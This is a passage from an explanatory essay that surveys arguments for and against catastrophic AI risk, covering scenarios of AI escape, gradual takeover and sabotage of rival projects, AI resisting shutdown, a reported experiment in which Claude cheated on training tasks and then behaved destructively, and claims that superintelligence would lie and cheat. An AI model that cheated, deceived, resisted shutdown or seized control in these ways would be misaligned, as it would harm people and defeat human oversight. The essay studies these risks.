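Finally, he argues that a distant threat is less urgent, partly because safety methods designed for today's AI may not suit whatever replaces it. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because AI companies have since begun to automate large parts of their own research with today's kind of AI.

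### The limits of intelligence in a complicated world

The third objection is that even if AI becomes extremely intelligent, this would not make it extremely powerful. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of this century. Alice might spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that other people shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and from the banks, shops and communications that let him benefit from them. A human-level AI on its own would be in Alice's position, and would need access to society to gain Bob's advantage.

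On this view, it is a mistake to expect a machine to achieve what a society can because it is more intelligent than one person. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician. A machine somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann wouldn't have built the bomb alone either. Grace adds that an AI may lack money, legal rights, allies and people's trust, and that its earnings would probably go to its owners. Intelligence doesn't reliably outweigh such advantages even among humans. Members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, don't run the world, and people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

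Grace's best guess is still that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's accumulated information and at coordinating with each other, which are the abilities that made humans powerful. This might put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument suggests, at least if people give them the same opportunities as humans. Her objection therefore weakens the case for risk from a single, isolated, highly intelligent AI much more than the case for risk from a large population of AIs with jobs.

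In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence has diminishing returns for long-term strategy in particular. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program that passes its tests, from long-term goals, such as running a country so that it prospers for a generation. People can judge a bridge design on its merits, but they can't judge a national strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. In the meantime, thousands of other people react to it in ways nobody can predict.

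A little arithmetic shows why more intelligence might not help much. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecaster who starts with an error of e and can tolerate an error of E can see ahead for

d × log₂(E / e) days.

When errors double every two days, making measurements ten times as precise extends the forecast by less than a week, and making them a thousand times as precise extends it by about 20 days. Barak and Edelman think politics and business are similarly sensitive to small changes, though they don't claim that either is chaotic in the full mathematical sense. On their view, an AI chief executive would therefore have little advantage over a human one, whereas an AI engineer would have a large advantage.

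Barak and Edelman also point out that people would have AI help against a malicious AI. If AI engineers are so useful, people can use them to find security flaws or to prove that critical software has none. The relevant contest is then between an AI with long-term goals and people with powerful AI tools that lack such goals. Barak and Edelman think the AI would have no insurmountable advantage.

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is fairly weak. Among Swedish men who took army tests, the chief executives of large companies scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if rapid information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But the gap between these averages is small, and we can infer little from it about a mind far outside the human range.

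The argument from chaos is stronger, although chaos limits prediction more than it limits power. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next month's weather by adjusting the sails as the wind changes, and a machine with faster reactions than a person's can adjust more often. Grace accepts that AI agents might have a substantial advantage in rapidly changing strategic situations. Some plans also need very little foresight. An attack on a power grid may be over in hours, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the country will look like in ten years.

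Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without taking it over. They separate capability from power and argue that human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. A new AI method must first become a product, then early users must adopt it, and then whole organisations must rearrange their work. According to *What will be left for us to work on?*, a later post in their newsletter of the same name as the paper, this last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering.

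Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow economic change, and even some of Kapoor and Narayanan's critics agree. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepted their account of the labour market but was much more worried about AI's risks. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. A criminal can already use AI against a hospital that may need years to reorganise itself around the technology.

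They wrote that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They hope society can become more resilient. Automated tools for finding software flaws have been superhuman in scale for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also admit that governments have done little of this so far, so their optimism depends partly on protections that are mostly not yet in place.

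If this objection is right, it rules out a takeover in which the AI outplans everyone. It doesn't rule out superintelligence or its sudden arrival, since a system might be brilliant and still fail to achieve its goals. It doesn't rule out serious harm either: Barak and Edelman say the risks from people using AI for warfare and manipulation are real, and they note that Stalin and Kim Jong-un have controlled nuclear weapons.

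Recent progress has confirmed one half of this objection but doesn't bear on the other. Barak and Edelman predicted that AI would surpass people in parts of science, and it now exceeds the best humans in parts of mathematics. But mathematical ability is not the same as power over the world. Winning an election or a war takes resources such as votes, factories and allies, and opponents change their strategy in response. Mathematical proofs involve neither difficulty, so Claude's progress on the Riemann hypothesis is poor evidence that AI could win an election or a war.

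AI agents can also work alone for much longer than they could in 2022. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code. They still accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Building an operating system is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long it takes, because people can test the system when it is finished.

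### Systems that only half pursue their goals

The fourth objection is about motivation. According to the standard argument, an AI will seize power because power helps with almost any goal. Grace doubts that real systems will follow this reasoning all the way to seizing power. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". Its designers could arrange these so that it reliably tidies the house. But the robot would not look for new ways to make the house tidier, and no reflex would lead it to improve itself or resist being switched off.

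Omohundro answered that inconsistent agents will repair themselves because inconsistency wastes their resources. Grace shows how a repair can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. If it still prefers bananas to pears, its preferences still form a circle, from apples to bananas to pears and back to apples. She suspects that repairs usually work better than this, but nobody has shown that an inconsistent agent that keeps repairing itself will end up as a maximiser.

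Customers may not want a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as the argument implies, they will also cause expensive trouble on a small scale, which will give companies a reason to build safer systems. Grace notes that this incentive is imperfect because some of the harm falls on other people.

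How far ahead an AI's goals reach matters as well. Someone who only wants to win the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to spend it raising money for chess lessons. Barak and Edelman think that the usual methods of training favour such short-term goals. If each step of a task has a probability q of ending in a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward after H steps is

(1 − q)^H.

With q at 1%, the chance is 37% for a hundred steps and about 0.004% for a thousand, so a system trained on very long tasks would almost never find out what works. Developers can get round this by rewarding partial progress. Barak and Edelman also admit that a system trained only on short tasks might accidentally acquire long-term goals, though they think preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI that is meant to have such goals.

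Even a long-term goal might not make a takeover worthwhile. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help a little, but it would take so much effort and resources that she never considers it. A takeover might be much easier for an AI, but the standard argument doesn't establish that it would be easy enough to go from a laughable option to obviously the best one.

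If real systems pursue goals this weakly, the objection removes the main reason to expect an AI to attempt a takeover. It has no bearing on whether or how quickly AI becomes superintelligent. The "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, would strengthen the objection. But a system doesn't need a long-term goal to tell a nurse the wrong dose or to comply with a terrorist's request for help. Wiener's war machine, for example, was dangerous because it was good at winning points in a game, even though it had no goals beyond the game.

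In 2022, Grace sketched a future in which customers mostly wanted systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world, and companies had no trouble building only those. That hasn't happened, and companies now compete to sell agents that pursue a task for hours. In another of her futures, AI systems plan and strategise for Walmart without wanting to remake the universe for Walmart's sake. That future is still possible, since persistence within a task doesn't show that a system wants anything once the task is over.

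Grace also tested the whole argument by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's, they seek power, and they can do things far beyond any individual. The argument would seem to imply that they will destroy the world, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. Grace conceded that there may be good reasons for the difference, such as that corporations consist of people and so can be reined in to some extent. But then the argument about AI has to include those reasons, and this one becomes less reassuring as corporations replace their staff with AI. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

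## The view that imperfect AI is dangerous enough

People who think imperfect AI is dangerous enough can accept much of what the sceptics say. They think AI could cause a catastrophe even if it stays uneven in its abilities, improves gradually and pursues its goals only weakly. They disagree about which features of the AI in the standard story are necessary for a catastrophe.

Sotala asks which single abilities would be enough to make an AI dangerous, even without broad competence. Critch and Krueger define dangerous AI by what it does to the Earth, whatever its intelligence. John Sotos's *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that people with narrow software could end civilisation before any superintelligence exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to be more capable than a Nobel Prize winner but doubts that it will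 pursue a single goal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on the large number of AI copies and doesn't assume superhuman ability.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala points out that superintelligence is worrying because it is assumed to include whatever abilities are needed to conquer the world. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were bad at physics or poetry. He calls such an ability a crucial capability and gives biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as examples. He expects that there are others nobody knows about yet.

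How capable an AI must be to pose serious risk depends on the world's defences. An AI that can design viruses is much more dangerous if vaccines take years to reach people than if they take weeks. So there is no fixed threshold, and nobody can tell whether an AI is dangerous by testing it alone. Sotala writes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter behind the framework, that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

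An AI could also do serious harm and still lose. One that killed two hundred million people before being defeated would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. Sotala thinks an AI with rivals might strike before it has a decisive advantage, since another AI could move first. It might act despite poor odds, or it might only want enough independence to resist more powerful AIs. In the usual story, by contrast, the AI behaves well until its advantage is decisive, because it has no reason to strike sooner.

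The AI would also need some freedom to act. It might escape, as in the usual story, but people might also release it. A company might do so for profit or because its competitors had. Terrorists might release an AI, as might people who believed that it deserved freedom or was perfectly safe, or a dying person acting out of desperation. The AI might even take control while still confined. If it advises a corporation and its advice has always been right, managers will not want to risk their careers by ignoring it.

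Sotala builds four example scenarios from these parts. One is the classic takeover of the standard story, the only one of the four that involves an intelligence explosion. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems, until the systems make all the decisions and too much depends on them for anyone to take control back. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs that are misaligned but not extremely capable, and some of these do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the last scenario, Google follows the suggestions of an AI strategy adviser, whose hard-to-understand code quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google dominates the world.

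### Adding up the routes

These scenarios are a reply to critics who find the standard story too detailed to be likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are three routes to catastrophe and that each has a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14.3%.

With ten such routes, the chance of a catastrophe would be 40%. Someone could find each route far-fetched and still have to admit that a catastrophe was fairly likely.

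Unfortunately for this argument, the routes probably aren't independent. They can overlap, as Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, noted: an AI that had gradually acquired power might later find a way to become far more powerful. They can also share a cause. Suppose that nothing happens on any of the three routes unless developers fail to align AI, that the chance of this failure is 10%, and that each route then has a 50% chance. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only

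0.10 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 8.8%.

However many routes we add, the total can't rise above 10%, because nothing happens if alignment succeeds.

The shared cause also changes which precautions are worthwhile. If the routes are independent, closing one of them lowers the total from 14.3% to 9.8%. If they share a cause, closing one only lowers it from 8.8% to 7.5%, because a misaligned AI still has two other routes. Halving the chance that alignment fails would lower it from 8.8% to 4.4%.

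Compared with independent routes, a shared cause makes it less likely that any of the three disasters happens, but it raises the chance of all three from one in 8,000 to one in 80. Amodei argues that AI failures could be linked in this way. AI companies use similar training methods, and most systems may derive from a handful of base models, so a method that fails in one system may fail in many others. This weakens some people's hope that well-behaved AIs will keep badly behaved ones in check, as people do with each other.

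Additional scenarios therefore strengthen the argument only to the extent that they rely on different assumptions. Five takeover scenarios that all require an AI to want power add little to one such scenario, because Grace's doubts about half-hearted AI count against all of them. A scenario in which a terrorist uses an obedient AI adds much more, since it doesn't require a misaligned AI.

### Prepotent AI

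Critch and Krueger call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The effects are at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse them, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try.

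An AI that people can't stop still counts as prepotent even if they might be able to steer its effects. The definition also includes a society of AI systems whose combined behaviour might be unstoppable, even if each system could be stopped on its own.

Bostrom's argument that nobody could stop a superintelligence seems to assume that it would be something like a rational agent. Critch and Krueger try to avoid that assumption by looking for "minimum viable existential risks", meaning specific sets of abilities that would be enough to threaten human survival. One is the ability to do science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together. Another is the social skill to talk nations into giving up their resources, which they compare to the role one man's words played in bringing about the Holocaust.

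Their third example is fast replication. A virus can kill a large animal by taking apart the animal's cells to copy itself, with the death as a side effect. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which is a narrow problem. An AI that copied itself and used up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene could destroy humanity in the same way.

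A sceptic might say that the comparison with a virus tells us little about AI, because a virus finds everything it needs inside a cell. AI software can only copy itself onto existing computers, which depend on chip factories and power stations that people run. To outgrow civilisation, an AI would first have to take over much of human industry or build its own. On this view, the comparison shows that something stupid can destroy something clever, but doesn't establish that a stupid AI could destroy us.

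The research example also involves a very powerful AI, since one that outperforms all the world's best scientists and engineers together is superhuman by any standard. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Critch worked, described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come first (*Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, 2020). That is plausible, but an AI can be much weaker than a superintelligence and still be very powerful.

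Critch and Krueger think that building a prepotent AI might lead to human extinction even if nobody intended it. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work on Mars. Any particular way of ruining these conditions is unlikely, but there are many ways, and the AI's effects on the planet would keep accumulating. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. Developers wouldn't choose an AI at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much care people take. They leave open how much would be enough.

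### People with narrow tools

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates the intelligence that makes decisions from the things that carry them out. An intelligence can do harm only through what he calls peripheral systems, such as weapons, laboratories or even words. Stalin could have a million people killed in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he couldn't have done it with the same brain in Switzerland.

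Sotos uses "savant" for a program that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few areas, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos thinks a malicious person with savant software could do this sooner, because he expects software that is excellent only at biology to come before a superintelligence, which has to be excellent at everything else too.

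To compare the two threats, he supposes that N people could each end civilisation, by which he means either human extinction or a profound loss of technology. If each of them has a small chance P of doing so in any given year, civilisation's median remaining lifetime is about

0.69 / (N × P) years.

With 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median wait is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens the wait by 28 days. With 30,000 such biologists, the median wait is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

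A superintelligence might be far more dangerous than a biologist, though. Sotos considers one with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which is equivalent to 50,000 extra biologists. He thinks it would add little danger because many people will be able to end civilisation before such a machine exists. But in the world with 3,000 biologists, his formula implies this machine would cut civilisation's median survival time from 231 years to 13. So superintelligence adds little danger only if people have already made the world extremely dangerous.

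Sotos thinks enough people may already have the skills to end civilisation with an engineered plague. About 180,000 people published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating such a plague, the median time until one appeared would be 3.8 years. Sotos called these numbers speculative. Civilisation has lasted more than five years since he wrote this, which would happen slightly less than 40% of the time if the estimate were right, so its survival is only weak evidence against him.

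The formula also assumes that everyone acts independently and that P doesn't change, whereas one AI could help thousands of people at once. Amodei adds that the people who can make a plague today rarely want to, because they are mostly highly educated, with good careers and a lot to lose. An AI that guided anyone through the work would give disturbed loners the same ability. If 100 such people joined the 3,000 biologists, and each of the 100 had a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year, the median would fall from 231 years to 53, although the number of capable people would have grown by only about 3%.

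### Amodei's case without a single goal

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay, published on 26 January 2026, more for its remedies than for its warnings. But the warnings include an argument that is unusual because Amodei agrees with the sceptics about a central part of the standard account of AI risk.

He rejects the claim that training an AI on many different tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power. In his view, the claim rests on mistaking a vague argument about incentives for a proof. It also assumes that AI models must pursue "a single, coherent, narrow goal", but Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far messier. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text. He believes that later training mostly selects among these personas and does much less to give the model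 a new goal.

Amodei accepts what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" version of the pessimistic argument. It holds that AI models develop many strange behaviours, for many different reasons. Some of these will be coherent, focused and persistent, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually for humanity as a whole. We don't need to know in advance which behaviours will cause the harm. An AI might act like the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity should die for the way it treats animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all other players. It might also have a power-hungry personality, without having reasoned that power would help it achieve other goals.

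One of Amodei's examples comes from an experiment at Anthropic. The company told Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then, in Amodei's description, decided that it must be a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help the researchers understand the tasks. The simplicity of the solution is a little reassuring, but the problem would be hard to predict from a theory of perfect goal pursuit. Amodei worries that there are many others like it, and that developers may discover some of them too late.

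Amodei's version is harder to refute than the standard argument because it doesn't depend on any one story. It is also vaguer, because he doesn't estimate what fraction of a model's strange behaviours are persistent or what fraction of those are destructive. If a model has a thousand strange behaviours and both fractions are one in ten, we should expect ten dangerous ones. If both are one in a thousand, we should expect 0.001. He claims only that the danger is real, not that it is probable.

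He still assumes that the AI is superhuman, though not that it is optimal. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten mental steps for every one of ours.

### Byrnes's reply

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its ends. He contrasts his view with a less pessimistic one that he loosely associates with Anthropic's employees, though he doesn't mention Amodei. He agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless, but he doesn't think this is much evidence about how superintelligence would behave.

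An AI that founds an innovative company and runs it successfully for years can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes knows of only two practical ways for it to find the right ones. It could imitate skilled people, or it could have desires about the future and search for actions that would fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism. He thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that they are fairly decent because the people they imitate are.

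But Byrnes thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. An AI that goes further has to search for whatever works, and this kind of search exploits loopholes. For example, the rule "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He concludes that either language models never become superintelligent and something more ruthless eventually does, or developers make them superintelligent by making them ruthless. He expects a new kind of AI but thinks the danger is the same either way.

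In the comments, Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years. Humanity, once in a similar position, invented science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and Byrnes argues that some measure of results would have to determine which ideas were worth keeping. Over the centuries, the models would learn more and more from that measure, until they had lost nearly all the decency they had learned from people.

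Some of Byrnes's readers weren't convinced. They argued that people also pursue goals and discover new things, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. An AI might similarly interpret what it learned in light of values it already had, they said, and developers could keep training its character while it learned. Byrnes replied that people who expect continual learning to go well tend not to have thought hard about how it would.

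In November 2026, Williams reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find. The proof weakens the claim that language models can't go far beyond what people already know. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because even a very hard proof is a much smaller achievement than thousands of years of science. One reader pointed out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes up a growing share of language models' training. If the new abilities come from reinforcement learning, developers have already begun the kind of training Byrnes worries about, and we will find out whether a decent character can survive it.

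If Byrnes is right, Amodei underestimates the danger from superintelligence. That wouldn't make weaker systems any safer, because a terrorist with a narrow AI tool is dangerous whichever of them is right.

### A stronger argument or a smaller disaster?

An argument that assumes less is harder to refute, provided that it still reaches the same conclusion. The problem for this position is that none of the arguments discussed here derives extinction from an AI that is unimpressive in every respect and has no human help. Sotala can do without superintelligence partly because he counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger still argue for a risk of extinction, but only from AI that nobody can stop. Sotos argues that modest software could end civilisation with the help of a person who wants to end it. Amodei's argument depends on AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses".

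An AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to kill millions, but that doesn't justify assigning a high probability to extinction. Thorstad makes a similar point about nuclear arsenals, which could kill millions without coming close to an existential catastrophe.

A smaller disaster could lead to a larger one, however. Sotala calls this possibility global turbulence: a catastrophe weakens institutions and makes it harder for countries to cooperate and plan ahead, so the next out-of-control AI does even more damage. Suppose that a later AI project has a 1% chance of causing extinction in normal times, and a 10% chance in the chaos after an earlier catastrophe. If the earlier catastrophe has a 14% chance of happening, the overall chance of extinction is

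0.86 × 1% + 0.14 × 10% ≈ 2.3%.

These numbers are invented too, but they show how a disaster that most people survive could more than double the risk of extinction. The calculated risk would be lower if the first disaster made governments more careful.

The gradual takeover could also be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, because humanity could permanently lose control over its future. No AI would have to outwit us, since people would give up control voluntarily. But the loss would have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, and we can often take back decisions we have delegated, even if doing so is expensive.

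Weaker AI should at least be easier to defend against. Sotala told a reader that the framework was meant both to persuade critics and to guide safeguards that might stop a "dumb" AI but not a superintelligence. Another reader realised that making society less vulnerable to other threats, such as pandemics, would also leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to cause harm.

Sotos similarly recommends assuming the worst about the intelligence and limiting what it can use. He thinks this might help even against a superintelligence, which would still have to wait if its plan required seven billion doses of smallpox. But he isn't optimistic about biological defences. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has a vaccine, and defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack because an attacker needs only one.

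## Whether general intelligence implies effectiveness in pursuing goals

The standard argument for AI risk requires an AI that is effective at achieving its goals. Many highly intelligent people fail to achieve theirs, so it isn't obvious that a highly intelligent AI would succeed. Whether it would depends partly on what "intelligent" means, and people who disagree about AI risk often use the word in different senses.

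### Definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter surveyed about 70 definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers before proposing their own in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wrote that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Under this definition, a highly intelligent machine is necessarily effective at pursuing goals.

Other definitions focus on mental abilities. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that intelligence is a very general mental capability, which includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. They accept that these capacities help, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Someone who reasons superbly but never finishes anything could count as highly intelligent under the experts' definition but would score low under Legg and Hutter's.

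Bostrom's usage of "intelligence" is somewhere in between. He meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" (quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*). This skill is useful for reaching goals, but people can have a skill without using it. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's position, argues that the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be better.

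Legg and Hutter also turned their definition into a formula. An agent, π, takes turns with an environment, μ. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count the most.

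Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A generalist that collects half the reward in each of the two simpler ones and nothing in the third scores about 0.19. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

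AIXI, an optimal theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, gets the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

Even a high score wouldn't guarantee success in any particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Each yes in the first twelve rounds earns the player the note, so any sensible player will say yes again in the thirteenth. But the man shoots anyone who says yes in that round, and a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive.

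Legg and Hutter's intelligence score is an average over all possible worlds, but AI risk concerns only ours. They suspect that people might not score especially high, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, yet people dominate the planet. An agent could similarly have a mediocre score and be very powerful in our world. The measure also supplies the agent's goal from outside, as a reward, so it doesn't measure what a system would pursue without rewards.

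### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduced the case to two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.

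Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and greater degrees of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An argument is invalid if its main term changes meaning between premises, so they tried giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout.

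If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. A machine built to make paperclips might conclude that making them doesn't justify mass killing.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. Go programs are already superhuman, but they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, a program would have to act outside the game, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it resists being switched off. Müller and Cannon think that a program able to do this should also be able to reflect on its goals. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but couldn't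 consider that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argued that a superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is bad only if it leads to fewer wins, and an intelligent program won't believe something false, just as greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

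A machine can reflect on its goal and still keep it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Dung gives the example of someone who wants their football team to win. Changing that goal might lead them to join the other side, which would hurt the team's chances.

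An AI can sometimes have reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to make 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because this will lead to more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out that such cases refute only a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't refute a weaker version, which requires only that each pairing be possible in some environment.

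Häggström admits that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent machine can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. But he argues that a machine could write excellent ethics papers and still turn everyone into paperclips. People who hold the second view would only have to say that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung doesn't find comforting.

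Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong. One reader offered a version of AIXI with limited computing time as a counterexample, since it would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. They replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, but AIXI still counts against the other half of their dilemma, because it considers every computable world that fits its observations, including worlds in which bribery works. So a machine could, in principle, consider options far outside the game without being able to question its goal.

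Evidence from people is inconclusive. Dung cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence helps people see what is wrong. But a reader in the LessWrong thread pointed out that Andrew Wiles (who proved Fermat's last theorem), a Buddhist seeking nirvana, and Hitler could all pursue their very different goals for years. General intelligence is evidently compatible with a wide range of lasting goals, including terrible ones.

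*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values evolved together. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so the paper calls a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal highly unrealistic. This is a reasonable account of animals, but developers don't have to select AI systems for survival. Dung notes that developers can train a system to maximise almost any score, and that some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether training on arbitrary scores could also produce a system that is good at many complex real-world tasks.

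The replies show that a very capable machine *could* have terrible goals, but not that it probably would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI treat the first claim as if it established the second, and the orthogonality thesis can't support the second on its own. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this might even be a catastrophic risk, so their objection barely weakens the case for worrying about imperfect AI.

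### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He doubted that intelligent machines would resemble a paperclip maximiser, which consistently pursues one goal. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, he argued, yet they pursue inconsistent goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. When language models did something unexpected, he saw poorly conceived behaviour that depended on small details of the prompt, and he almost never saw them pursue a clear alternative goal.

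To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, shuffled the lists, and made sure nobody ranked both qualities.

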